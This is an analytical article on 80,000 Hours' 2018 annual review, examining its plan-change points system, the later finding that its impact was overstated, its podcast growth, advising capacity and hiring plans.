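# 80,000 Hours' annual review of 2018: career changes, podcast growth and how clearly it explained its priorities

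## What was the 2018 review, and how did 80,000 Hours count its results?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice based on that research. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in October 2011. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life. It is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Every year it published a review to tell donors and other supporters about its results, costs and plans.

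In 2018, 80,000 Hours was part of the same legal entity as the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, though it ran itself independently for most purposes (*Annual review December 2017*, 2017). The Centre's operations team handled 80,000 Hours' finance, legal compliance and human resources.

80,000 Hours published a career guide, profiles of global problems, career reviews, a podcast and a job board online. Its staff also gave one-on-one career advice in person, which they called coaching until 2018 and advising afterwards, and had begun to headhunt for specific vacancies. 80,000 Hours (2019) described its audience as talented graduates aged 20 to 35, though the review's appendix gives the range as 20 to 40. People typically read the website for several years and slowly decided to change career, but 80,000 Hours found that almost none of the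 most valuable changes happened without some personal contact with its staff or the wider movement.

The review names five problem areas as the main focus: shaping the development of artificial intelligence, reducing biological risks, researching global priorities, building effective altruism, and improving how institutions make decisions. The choice reflects longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours thought a shortage of people with the right skills held these areas back more than a shortage of money did.

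Within them, 80,000 Hours most wanted people to enter certain careers, which it called "priority paths". *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018), posted on 30 September, announced a list of ten. AI policy and technical AI safety research head the list. The others include biorisk research, operations management, grantmaking, expertise on China, and quantitative trading by people who intend to give away much of their pay. 80,000 Hours called the paths "extremely competitive", and it chose whom to advise accordingly. It rated roughly the top fifth of applicants for advising as "tier 1", based on their chance of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact and how much the staff could help. A typical tier 1 applicant had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read the website's material on AI safety and wanted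 help getting into a relevant graduate programme. Another example was a doctor hoping to move into biorisk.

### The review and its appendix

Staff drafted both documents in December 2018 and published them in May 2019. 80,000 Hours said it had waited to hear from some of its largest donors so that others would know its funding position before it asked them for money. Most of the figures are therefore current as of December 2018, though staff added a few notes on hiring in April 2019.

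The main review is a readable summary. The appendix is a long set of notes that staff had checked less thoroughly and did not expect anyone to read from start to finish. 80,000 Hours released the notes in that condition because of its norm of "defaulting to transparency". The appendix contains most of the detail on how 80,000 Hours measured its results, including the frankest criticism of the method. Milan Griffes (2019), in *[Link] 80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, posted the review on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 8 May 2019, remarked that it had no summary that was easy to excerpt, and quoted the passage on high-value career changes instead.

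### From a survey answer to a rating

80,000 Hours measured its results by counting "plan changes". It recorded one when someone said they had changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff collected these reports through website surveys and by asking the people they had advised.

They then sorted the reports into categories labelled 1, 10, 100 and 1000 by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. To estimate this, they judged how likely the person was to have made the change anyway and how much more good the new path would do than the old one. They also tried to allow for the fact that 80,000 Hours had often only brought forward a move that would have come later. 80,000 Hours wrote that these adjustments could reduce the value of a change by 80% or more in some cases and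 by 20% or less in others.

The appendix describes what usually fell into each category:

| Rating | Typical plan changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging a share of income to charity through the group Giving What We Can (about a quarter of cases); switching degree subject to gain better skills and credentials; having about a 10% chance of a rated-10 change |
| 10 | Taking a junior job at an effective altruism nonprofit; starting graduate school with AI safety in view; having roughly a 10% chance of a rated-100 change |
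| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; managing an effective altruism nonprofit; having a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year and planning to donate |
| 1000 | Much like a rated-100 change, but with about ten times the impact |

Many of these ratings reflect what the staff expected a career change to lead to. A student who has just begun a doctorate, for example, has not yet made any AI system safer. The staff say they leaned towards caution, rating uncertain or merely promising changes lower than they thought the changes were worth. For a rating of 100, they usually wanted evidence that the person had followed through.

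Staff checked higher-rated changes more thoroughly. For the most valuable ones, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and usually asked donors and relevant organisations to estimate what the change was worth. If someone had gone into AI safety research, for example, they might ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess at the person's potential. In 2018 staff stopped carefully rating every website survey response. Instead, they read each one quickly, picked out possible rated-10 changes, and estimated the number of rated-1 changes among the rest from a random sample. They also dropped an older 0.1 category, which contributed very little, and began formally recording negative changes, where they thought they had made someone's career less useful.

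### Points, and what happened to them later

Each plan change earned the number of points in its label. 80,000 Hours called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC points. In the example from the appendix's glossary, two rated-10 changes and one rated-1 change make 21 points (10 + 10 + 1).

Staff revised their ratings as they learned more. Suppose someone received advice in 2013, reported a change that staff rated 1 in 2014, and did well enough for staff to raise the rating to 10 in 2015. That person adds one point to the 2014 total and nine to the 2015 total. In the tables that count people, the same person appears twice, once as a rated-1 change and once as a rated-10 change. At the top of the scale, an upgrade from 100 to 1000 adds 900 points in a single year. Staff also lowered ratings when people did not carry out their plans.

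A year's total therefore reflects what 80,000 Hours learned that year about all of its past work, and is a poor measure of what it achieved that year. 80,000 Hours estimated that people took about a year after joining the newsletter to report any change, and on average another two years to reach a rating of 100. It kept the method because it saw no simple way to assign a change to a particular year.

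80,000 Hours also thought the labels were too close together. It had meant ten rated-10 changes to be worth about as much as one rated-100 change, and had first pictured a rated-100 change as equal to between $1 million and $10 million in donations to a fund for long-term causes. By the end of 2017 it valued the average change in the four categories at $7,000, $100,000, $1.6 million and $20 million. Divided by 10,000, those values are 0.7, 10, 160 and 2,000, almost identical to the appendix's "updated weightings" of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000. Under the updated weightings, about 214 rated-1 changes equal one rated-100 change, compared with 100 under the original labels. Both sets of points appear in the two documents, and they give different results for the same year.

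### One law student's case

80,000 Hours presented Cullen O'Keefe's case as an example of a career change rated 100. O'Keefe was studying law at Harvard and was already interested in effective altruism when he applied for advice in 2017. He was considering corporate law, so that he could donate from a high salary, as well as environmental or prison law. Peter McIntyre, an advisor at 80,000 Hours, suggested that AI policy might suit him and introduced him to several people in the field. O'Keefe went on to intern at the Center for the Governance of AI, which was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, and was then offered a job. When the review came out, he was working there part time and planned to join OpenAI after his degree.

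The rating depended on how valuable O'Keefe's new path was and how likely he was to have taken it without 80,000 Hours. People in the field had told 80,000 Hours that he was among the most promising young researchers in long-term AI policy. O'Keefe himself put the chance that he would have been on that path anyway at under 5%. 80,000 Hours thought this was probably too low, but considered the change very valuable even if the true figure was much higher. His estimate seems hard to check, because it concerns what would have happened without 80,000 Hours.

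Part of the rating was a forecast about O'Keefe's next job, and that forecast held up. O'Keefe (2020) wrote in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* that he had graduated in May 2019 and joined OpenAI's policy team that August. He has stayed in the field since, and is now managing director of research at LawAI, an institute that works on law and AI, according to its *Cullen O'Keefe* page.

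### Sharing the credit

The Center also contributed to O'Keefe's move by giving him the internship and the job offer, as did the experts he met by giving their time. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was only partly responsible for the good done in such cases, even when the change would not have happened without it. Its points could not easily reflect this shared responsibility, and a footnote in the appendix shows why.

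80,000 Hours imagined a woman named Sally who makes a career change worth 50 units of good after group A spends 49 hours helping her and group B spends one. If she needed help from both groups to make the change, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 50 units. Together they claim 100 units for a change worth 50, and group B gets as much credit for one hour as group A gets for 49. If help from either group alone would have been enough, neither gets any credit for the change they brought about, because Sally would have made it with only the other's help.

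80,000 Hours admitted that the system was not ideal. It said it had considered other ways to share credit and found major complications or drawbacks in each, but it did not describe them.

Five months after the review came out, Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* for one alternative, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how parties who work together might divide what they gain. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. In the first version of Sally's story, whichever group joins first adds nothing and the other adds 50, so each group's share is 25. In the second version, the first group adds 50 and the other adds nothing, so each share is again 25. The shares always sum to the value created, as the EA Forum's *Shapley values* entry notes, so this method avoids both double counting and the case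 where nobody gets credit.

But group B still receives half the credit for one hour's work, and that imbalance was part of what had bothered 80,000 Hours. How much the imbalance matters depends on how the credit is used. A donor deciding where one more hour of help would do the most good has some reason to value an hour like group B's highly. When a donor adds up the credit claimed by several organisations, though, the total should not exceed the good that was done, and raw counterfactual figures can add up to more than that. The IASPC total was a sum of such figures, in a small movement where several groups often advised the same people.

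### The aim for 2018

Until late 2017 the top rating was 10. 80,000 Hours then concluded that its rated-10 changes differed in value by a factor of a hundred or more, so it added ratings of 100 and 1000. It made rated-100 changes its goal for the following year. By its estimates, changes rated 100 or above accounted for more than half of the good it had done. It also thought that one more rated-100 change would be easier to get than a hundred more rated-1 changes, and that pursuing rated-1000 changes would mean a major departure from its existing programmes.

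80,000 Hours had recorded only ten rated-100 changes at that point, so it could not tell whether its method was dependable or it had just been lucky. It wanted a process it could repeat and then expand, which the appendix calls a "machine". Suitable people would learn about the priority paths from articles and podcast episodes, and advisors would then pick out the most promising people, help them choose, and introduce them to employers and researchers.

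It also set a target in points. With only modest effort, it expected to record about 600 rated-1 changes, 25 rated-10 changes and three rated-100 changes in 2018. These add up to 1,150 points, which 80,000 Hours gave as about 1,100 and doubled to set a target of 2,200. It warned that the outcome would depend heavily on a few people, so it could do everything right and still miss the target, while a single rated-1000 change would provide almost all the extra points it needed.

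## Did 80,000 Hours cause more career changes in 2018, and can the count be trusted?

80,000 Hours recorded 1,713 points in 2018, which was 23% fewer than in 2017 and short of its target of 2,200. The number of plan changes fell in three of the four categories. Only changes rated 100, which staff had made their main aim, increased.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated-1 plan changes | 632 | 487 |
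| Rated-10 plan changes | 50 | 38 |
| Rated-100 plan changes | 2 | 10 |
| Rated-1000 plan changes | 1 | 0 |
| Total points | 2,211 | 1,713 |
| Total with updated weightings | 3,072 | 2,068 |

Multiplying out the 2018 column gives 487 + 380 + 1,000 = 1,867 points, which is 154 more than the total. Corrections that 80,000 Hours lists separately explain 74 of these: staff lowered the ratings of seven changes rated 10 in earlier years, removing 70 points, and recorded four negative changes of one point each. The remaining 80 points probably come from upgrades, since a change that moves from 10 to 100 adds only 90 points but is counted here as 100. Eight such upgrades would account for exactly 80 points and also give the updated total of 2,068, though the number eight is an inference.

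The totals depend heavily on the scale. At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours put that year's total at 1,205 points on its old scale and at roughly 2,400 once it had added the ratings of 100 and 1000. A year later, after staff had dropped the 0.1 category and corrected some ratings, the figure for 2017 was 2,211, or 3,072 with the updated weightings. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that supplied half the money 80,000 Hours raised in 2017, had forecast a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 impact-adjusted changes that year. The total fell short of 1,500 on the scale in use when the forecast was made but easily exceeded it on the new one.

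### Why the total fell

Most of the fall is due to one person's career change, the only one rated 1000 in 2017, which added about 900 points to that year's total. Without it, the total would have grown by 31% in 2018. Staff had thought there was only a 25–50% chance of recording another, so they were not surprised when none appeared. The lack of one is not evidence about whether the work had become better or worse.

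The drop in rated-1 changes looks like a result of collecting fewer survey responses. Staff removed several prominent survey requests from the website because they brought in many reports of little value. The number of people who completed an impact survey then fell by 41%, from 6,680 to 3,909. Rated-1 changes fell by only 23%, so staff found more of them per response than before, as one would expect if the removed requests had mostly attracted weak reports.

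The fall in rated-10 changes, from 50 to 38, matters more, because many rated-100 changes start out as rated-10 changes. Staff believed they had become stricter about awarding a 10 and that the 2018 figure was about 20% too low. 80,000 Hours includes this drift in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors. If 38 is 20% too low, the 2017 standard would have produced about 48, and strictness explains nearly all of the fall. But the 20% is a rough guess by the people who did the rating.

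Staff also had less time for advising than they had planned, mainly because they unexpectedly lost a colleague for more than six months. 80,000 Hours estimated that it missed out on 100 to 300 points as a result. It also raised the more worrying possibility that the advice itself had become less effective. Staff thought their advising hours had fallen by between 0% and 20% since 2017. Rated-10 changes per hour fell by 24% if the hours stayed the same, but by only 5% if the hours fell by 20%. Allowing for the stricter standard as well turns that 5% drop into a rise of about 19%. These estimates are crude, since not every rated-10 change came from advising, and they vary too widely to show whether the advice became less effective.

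People's own accounts give some reason to doubt that advising was the main problem. 80,000 Hours asked people whose career changes were rated 10 what had mattered most. Mentions of one-on-one advising fell from 14 in 2017 to 12 in 2018, while mentions of its online research rose from 16 to 21. Other personal contact, such as conversations in the community, informal chats with staff and events, fell most sharply, from 12 mentions to 3.

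80,000 Hours missed its target by 487 points (coincidentally also the number of rated-1 changes), though the appendix also gives the shortfall as 580 in two places. With the updated weightings, the shortfall is 62 points, or 127 elsewhere in the same document. 80,000 Hours argued that on those weightings any one of several things could explain the miss, including the missing rated-1000 change, the fall in rated-1 changes and the lost advising time. But the fall in rated-1 changes was worth only about 100 points, enough to explain a shortfall of 62 but not 127. On the original weightings, another rated-1000 change was the only one of these three that would have been enough by itself.

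The target was also demanding, at double what 80,000 Hours had expected to record with modest effort. The organisation easily beat that forecast for rated-10 and rated-100 changes and missed it only for rated-1 changes.

### When the ten rated-100 changes began

80,000 Hours recorded ten career changes rated 100 in 2018, as many as in all earlier years together. It took this as encouraging evidence that it had a repeatable process, but acknowledged in the appendix that the ten were mainly due to work in earlier years and provided little evidence of how well its 2018 work had gone. People took an average of 1.2 years to reach a rating of 100 after receiving advice, and some could take more than three. If eight of the ten were upgrades from a lower rating, staff had already counted those people once.

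Habiba Islam's career change, which 80,000 Hours newly recorded in 2018, had an even longer history. As an Oxford student in 2011, she went to the organisation's first presentation and then pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000. She trained as a barrister and became a consultant. In 2018 she took an administrative post serving the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, after William MacAskill and 80,000 Hours separately encouraged her to apply. The table records her change in a single column, although some of the work behind it happened in 2018 and some seven years earlier.

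Comparing 2018 with earlier years is also difficult because staff reconstructed the older rated-100 figures afterwards, but looked for such changes throughout 2018. They described the number of upgrades to 100 in 2018 as unusually large and did not know whether it would continue. Only about half of the ten seemed to owe much to the kind of content and advice that 80,000 Hours could expand. Such changes also came from the founders' personal contacts, which might be harder to expand with extra money.

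Two years later, 80,000 Hours said it did not think it had caused as many career changes in 2018 or 2019 as in 2017, which it called disappointing given its higher budget. It was unsure why 2017 had been so good. Its leading guess was that the website's rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had reached a new audience, and that the people easiest to help had changed course at about the same time. This judgement is more useful here than the points recorded in each year because it concerns when 80,000 Hours did the work that led to the changes. However, changes from 2018 and 2019 had had less time to mature, so the gap might narrow later.

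### Harm and other gaps in the count

80,000 Hours had recorded only five negative career changes in its history, four in 2018 rated −1 each and an older one rated −10. Together they subtracted 14 points from a total of about 6,000. 80,000 Hours published no details, in case readers could identify the people involved.

Staff expected that they had missed other cases, so they added a survey question about how 80,000 Hours had made people's careers worse. But people put off by the website are unlikely to answer its survey. Serious harm can also take years to become apparent. In its review of 2021–2022, 80,000 Hours reported that before 2019 an advisor had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person they advised went on to publish work to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. If the worst happened,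 a rating of −1 would greatly understate the harm.

Other gaps make the total too low. Some people change careers because of 80,000 Hours and never report it. The total also leaves out future results of past work. 80,000 Hours expected its website and community to keep producing about 1,000 points a year even if it cut its activities drastically.

### What the points cost

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had spent a total of $3.2 million and 27 years of full-time staff work. It had recorded about 6,000 points, equivalent to 60 career changes rated 100. 80,000 Hours said that 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 staff-years.

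These two figures come from different totals. The dollar figure fits the updated total of 7,187 points, and the staff figure fits the original total of 5,981. Using one total at a time gives the following:

| | Original points | Updated weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100 points | $54,000 and 0.45 staff-years | $45,000 and 0.38 staff-years |
| Cost per rated-100 change | $54,000 and 0.45 staff-years | $68,000 and 0.57 staff-years |

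The second row differs because a rated-100 change counts for 150 points under the updated weightings.

The slip affects the main claim about value. 80,000 Hours thought the median rated-100 change added a year or more of work to a top problem area, after allowing for what would have happened anyway. It assumed this work was about as effective as its own staff's. Since each change had taken 0.45 staff-years, and the money spent seemed relatively minor, it concluded that the value was more than double what it had put in. One year divided by 0.45 is 2.2, but with the updated weightings, which 80,000 Hours considered more accurate, the ratio is 1.8.

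The 27 years also leave out freelancers, interns, volunteers and a share of the Centre for Effective Altruism's operations staff. Including them raises the total to 45.8 years and lowers the ratio on the original points to 1.3. That ratio is probably too low, because an hour of a volunteer's time may not be worth as much to the movement as an hour of a senior employee's.

80,000 Hours also asked donors and researchers in the community to put a dollar value on rated-100 changes. They typically valued getting someone into such a role several years sooner at $1 million to $3 million in donations to a fund for long-term causes. That is roughly 18 to 55 times the $54,000 in spending, far higher than "more than double", because it leaves out the value of staff time. If a year of good work in these fields is worth $1 million to $3 million, then a year of equally effective work by 80,000 Hours' staff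 is worth the same, and 0.45 years of it costs $450,000 to $1.35 million. Adding that to the $54,000 brings the ratio down to about two.

80,000 Hours wrote that it knew of many criticisms of the method behind these valuations, including significant reasons why it could overstate the organisation's impact, and it encouraged prospective donors to make their own assessments. It listed some of the difficulties in the appendix, such as diminishing returns and "hugely different views about the value of additional funding". It had also lost confidence in a related survey, in which leaders of the movement put a value on their recent hires, because it thought it had given too little attention to how much of senior staff's time a new recruit can take up. For similar reasons, it stopped publishing a dollar estimate of what its own staff could have achieved elsewhere.

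The all-time cost per point also rose by 27% in 2018, after falling for four years. 80,000 Hours replied that it had nearly doubled its spending on work that would take several years to produce results, and that one more career change rated 1000 would have kept the cost per point flat.

### The follow-up interviews

Ajeya Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which announced in November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Her employer had a lot of money at stake. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists a two-year grant of $4,795,803, which Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2019.

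Cotra contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described its role as significantly smaller than it had claimed. She estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019.

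80,000 Hours then re-examined its own cases and decided that it had been too optimistic about how easily it could change the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have received help from others. Caleb W, one of the examples in the appendix, was already committed to reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes when he applied for advice in 2017. He went on to a highly ranked master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University, and thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path anyway. But he thought the likely alternative was a less prestigious degree or a government job in New Zealand, with the same goal. The value of the advice is hard to measure because it depends on the difference between his actual career and a fairly similar one that nobody can observe.

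By the end of 2018, staff had rated about 20 changes at 100 or above, and five of those failed the new standard. Removing five would not halve the total, so Cotra's estimate implies that many of the remaining changes were also worth less than their ratings. 80,000 Hours said it was unsure how large the correction should be, though it believed its new standard was similar to hers. Her estimate also relies on people's guesses about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Still, they were answering more detailed questions, from someone outside the organisation.

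80,000 Hours admitted several other faults:

- It had misjudged cases where it only brought a move forward. Michael Page, a former lawyer who became a policy adviser at OpenAI, thought he had entered this kind of work two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours. Someone who moves later usually spends the extra years gaining skills and contacts, so the benefit of moving early is smaller than it looks. The ratings did not properly allow for this.
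- Its estimates of what staff could have done elsewhere were confused, in a way that probably made its work look more cost-effective.
- Its case studies were often unclear and sounded more optimistic than staff intended.
- Staff had rated changes inconsistently and had not investigated the top ones thoroughly enough.
- It had put a lot of effort into the points, although many donors did not find them useful and they often did little to help staff set priorities.

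Open Philanthropy was discounting the total two years before 80,000 Hours did. When it explained its first grant in May 2017, it described some of 80,000 Hours' documents as "salesy" and thought they gave 80,000 Hours too much credit and the rest of the movement too little. Nick Beckstead, who led that investigation, was fairly confident that "at least half" of the points represented something meaningful and valuable. Half was his minimum, and he thought the rated-10 changes were worth somewhat more than their points.

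### What a halving does to "more than double"

If the changes were worth half as much as 80,000 Hours believed, a rated-100 change produced half a year of extra work and took 0.45 years of staff time. The ratio of extra work to staff time then falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and to roughly 1 once money is included. With the updated weightings, the ratio is about 0.9 before money is included.

80,000 Hours wrote in its 2017 review that any ratio above 1 makes a project worthwhile, provided the costs include what the staff could have done instead. After the halving, its ratio for work up to 2018 is close to 1. The true ratio could be higher, because the original claim was "a year or more" of work. The calculation also leaves out the future results of past work and any good or harm that never appeared as a plan change.

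Even after being halved, donors' valuations of a career change range from $500,000 to $1.5 million, at least nine times the $54,000 spent per change. A donor who accepts Cotra's correction can therefore still consider 80,000 Hours a bargain if they doubt that its staff would have done anything as useful elsewhere, but has little reason to if they think the staff would have done equally good work at another organisation. Open Philanthropy followed the 2019 grant with another of $3,457,284 and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before.

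### The end of the points

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time staff year on two replacements for the points. For "top plan changes", staff investigate in depth the few cases that account for most of the expected value. They ask what else influenced the person and require stronger evidence before concluding that 80,000 Hours changed the person's career. "Criteria-based plan changes" cover a wider group and have clearer rules, so staff can rate them faster and agree on ratings more often. 80,000 Hours (2020) released its 2019 review with a seven-page summary of updates on its historical impact.

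Under the new system, rating a top change still takes many judgement calls, and criteria-based changes still appear long after the work that led to them. 80,000 Hours was unsure whether the number of criteria-based changes was a good guide to the number of top changes, and it suspected that both counts missed a substantial part of its impact.

In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 criteria-based changes and a net 11 top ones. Staff had added 12 and removed one older case that, on reassessment, no longer met the criteria.

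## How did the podcast grow, and could staff and money keep up?

Rob Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, interviewing experts about pressing problems and careers, often for two or three hours. In 2018 80,000 Hours released 34 episodes, totalling 66 hours, and subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000, which met its target. Wiblin spent only about two days a week on the show, and Keiran Harris worked two-thirds time as its producer, so together they did roughly one full-time job.

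The average recent episode had about 14,000 downloads. The most popular episodes on the podcast's own feed were interviews with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether higher education is mostly signalling (16,600), the economist Robin Hanson on hidden motives (15,800), and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (15,100). An interview with the economist Tyler Cowen had 13,900 downloads there and 60,000 more on Cowen's feed. About ten volunteers from the audience rated episodes for enjoyment and usefulness, and they gave their highest scores to different episodes, with Tara Mac Aulay on operations management (4.4 out of 5), Allan Dafoe on AI strategy (4.3) and Holden Karnofsky on Open Philanthropy (4.3). All three episodes concern work that 80,000 Hours was trying to get people into.

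### More hours from the same number of visitors

The website had 1.6 million unique visitors in 2018, no more than the year before, but 80,000 Hours estimated that the time people spent on its content each month rose by 60%. This total includes time on the website and estimated podcast listening time. Listeners stay much longer than readers, and the average person who started an episode heard more than half of it. So the growth came mainly from a fairly small group of people who listened for hours.

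Downloads are a poor guide to how much people listened. If each download had meant half an episode heard, 14,000 downloads per episode across 66 hours of interviews would come to about 460,000 hours of listening. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours put total listening at 128,881 hours for 2020 and 374,880 for 2024, when the audience was far larger. Many of the 2018 downloads were probably never played. The appendix's claim that "probably thousands of people" had heard tens of hours of interviews is therefore safer than the main review's suggestion that the 15,000 subscribers had often heard that much.

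Written work suffered as 80,000 Hours concentrated on the podcast. It released 24 new articles or pages in 2018 and attributed its flat web traffic to the decision to write fewer articles. It had the equivalent of well under one full-time writer. Benjamin Todd, the chief executive, was the main author of the key ideas series but also had to manage the organisation, and only about half of the series had been drafted by the end of the year. The old career guide, which staff considered too basic for the people they most wanted to reach, remained the main introduction to the website.

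### Did listening change careers?

80,000 Hours thought long interviews suited tier 1 applicants because these people needed more depth than the guide offered. One listener wrote that they had already read and heard a lot about AI safety, but that the Christiano interview "really made the ideas click".

There was little evidence that listening led to plan changes. Many people who had already made rated-10 changes, or were already active in effective altruism, told 80,000 Hours that they were fans. This suggests that the podcast appealed to the right people, but not that it changed their careers. Respondents to the annual impact survey only started to mention the podcast in November 2018. In the clearest case in the appendix, Habiba Islam became happy to take a job focused on the long-run future after talking to staff and listening to the podcast, especially the episode with the philosopher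 Toby Ord. But MacAskill and 80,000 Hours had both contacted her about the job, so it is hard to say how much the podcast added.

80,000 Hours may also have missed some career changes among listeners. According to its mistakes page, it found in 2019 that requests to fill in its impact survey worked much less well on the podcast than in the newsletter.

Hutchinson (2025), in *changes to the 80k podcast*, cited better evidence from a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of what had drawn people into work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% called the podcast an important part of that influence. The answers are self-reported and cover several more years of episodes, but they support the bet 80,000 Hours made in 2018.

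### The forecast and the audience since

80,000 Hours expected each episode in 2019 to add at least 300 subscribers, so it forecast that 30 episodes would raise the total from 15,000 to 23,000. The correct sum is 24,000. Its later published subscriber figures begin in 2020, at 32,369 across Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube. If growth between the two counts was steady, the podcast had 22,000 to 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2019. The forecast was therefore probably about right, unless the counts covered different platforms.

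Subscribers reached 99,416 in 2024 and about 127,000 by November 2025, according to Hutchinson. By June 2025 people were spending time on the podcast at a rate of 560,000 hours a year, and YouTube accounted for 64% of that month's total. 80,000 Hours cautioned that its YouTube audience might be less engaged. The podcast has far more staff than in 2018. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 describes a team growing to ten. The podcast had four hosts in August 2026, according to De Santis's post *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*.

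### The queue for advice

80,000 Hours believed most valuable career changes needed some personal contact, so a larger audience was of limited use without advisors. Advising was already full at the start of 2018, so staff closed applications and set up a waitlist. Although 80,000 Hours did not actively promote the waitlist, 3,800 people joined it during the year, and more than 1,000 were still waiting on 1 December. Staff advised 217 people, though figures in the appendix range from 211 to 223, and about 80% said they would recommend the service.

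The waitlist makes the unmet demand look larger than it was. Staff invited 2,098 people on it to apply, 23% did, and staff rated 16% of those applications tier 1. That is about 77 people, or under 4% of those invited. 80,000 Hours assumed that about 10% of the list was tier 1, half the usual share among applicants, because joining a waitlist is much easier than applying. On that assumption, the 1,000 people still waiting included about 100 tier 1 applicants. At the rate found among those invited, they included fewer than 40. The appendix estimates that one full-time advisor can see 300 people a year.

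80,000 Hours had other reasons to expect more applicants. About a third of tier 1 applicants came through other routes, such as referrals, and it had not advertised advising to its 210,000 newsletter subscribers. It was confident that promotion would double or triple the number of tier 1 applicants.

80,000 Hours ended the year with two advisors: Michelle Hutchinson, who had recently joined, and Niel Bowerman, who specialised in AI policy. Bowerman had spent much of 2018 on research and writing. He surveyed 134 people about what kept them from entering AI policy, and found that the main obstacle was too little information about concrete options. He advised 46 people on that path. Peter McIntyre, who had advised Cullen O'Keefe, began working full time on headhunting in September.

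### Why plan for only four advisors?

80,000 Hours planned to hire two more advisors in 2019. Milan Griffes asked on the EA Forum why it would stop at four when so many people wanted advice. He estimated from the 2018 figures that each advisor could see about 100 people a year, so four could see about 400. He suggested three possible reasons: too few good advisor candidates, too few tier 1 applicants, or too little money.

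Aaron Gertler replied that growing well takes time, and that quadrupling the number of advisors in a year could lead to clashes between staff, advice that drifted from the intended message, and more work for managers and the operations team. Griffes answered that in his experience growth was fairly straightforward while a team had fewer than 15 people. Gertler had heard from chief executives that an organisation changes fundamentally when it triples in size. He later found a passage in the review where 80,000 Hours called five hires a year manageable and warned that many more would take up most of the staff's time and put the culture at risk. He was still unsure how much this mattered compared with other factors.

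The appendix shows that Griffes's figure of 100 people per advisor was too low. Staff spent only 560 hours on advising in 2018, including preparation and follow-up, while 80,000 Hours estimated that a full-time advisor has about 900 hours a year for this work, so advising took about 0.6 of one full-time job. Four full-time advisors could see about 1,200 people a year, but 80,000 Hours thought it would attract only about 500 tier 1 applicants a year, even with more promotion. The supply of suitable applicants, Griffes's second suggestion, therefore looks like a limit on hiring more than four advisors.

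Later figures support the higher estimate of how many calls an advisor can take. 80,000 Hours again had four advisors at the end of 2025, and it aimed for roughly 300 calls in the following quarter, a rate of about 300 per advisor per year.

### Hiring and its cost

The team grew by 35% in 2018, from 9.3 to 12.6 full-time equivalents including freelancers. The two new full-time hires were Hutchinson, who had run Giving What We Can and helped to launch the Global Priorities Institute, and Howie Lempel, a former programme officer at Open Philanthropy who joined to work on research and strategy. 80,000 Hours said hiring had gone better than it expected, though five other work trials ended without a permanent hire.

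Until April 2018 Todd managed almost everyone himself. He then appointed five team leads and handed most of the hiring to them. If each lead could manage three or four people, the organisation had room for about ten more staff.

But the leads were also the people best placed to improve the programmes. 80,000 Hours estimated that making one hire a year would take about 20% of a lead's time. Five hires would therefore take a full year of a lead's time, not counting training. A heavy push on hiring would also cut content by 25–50% and advising by a similar amount, with few benefits for a year or two.

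80,000 Hours had overlooked this cost in its survey of what leaders of the movement thought their recent hires were worth. The 2018 answers were similar to the previous year's, which 80,000 Hours took as a sign of some stability, but respondents could have left the cost out both times. 80,000 Hours added clearer warnings to the published results and planned to interview managers about how they made their estimates. It did not think the problem changed its core advice.

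Progress on diversity was slow. 80,000 Hours met its goal of hiring one person from an underrepresented background, widened its pool of candidates and introduced a generous maternity leave policy. At the end of 2018 its full-time staff were still eight white men and one white woman. Its freelancers were six women and six men, some of them people of colour. By April 2019 three more candidates from underrepresented backgrounds had accepted offers.

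80,000 Hours moved from the UK to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, partly because it expected hiring to be easier there. Two years later hiring was not "obviously better", and it decided to move to London. 80,000 Hours thought that moving to the Bay Area might have been a mistake and that it should have given more weight to where senior staff wanted to live in the long term. Todd also spent much of 2018 looking for a San Francisco office, and might otherwise have produced several more articles. The 2019 budget included about $304,000 for moving office and country, and Todd expected the move to take several months of his time.

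### The plan for 25 staff

80,000 Hours wanted to grow to about 25 people in three years: ten on the web and research teams, ten advisors and headhunters, and five in operations and management. Within five years it hoped to record 10,000 points a year on the updated weightings (range 3,000 to 30,000), compared with about 2,000 in 2018.

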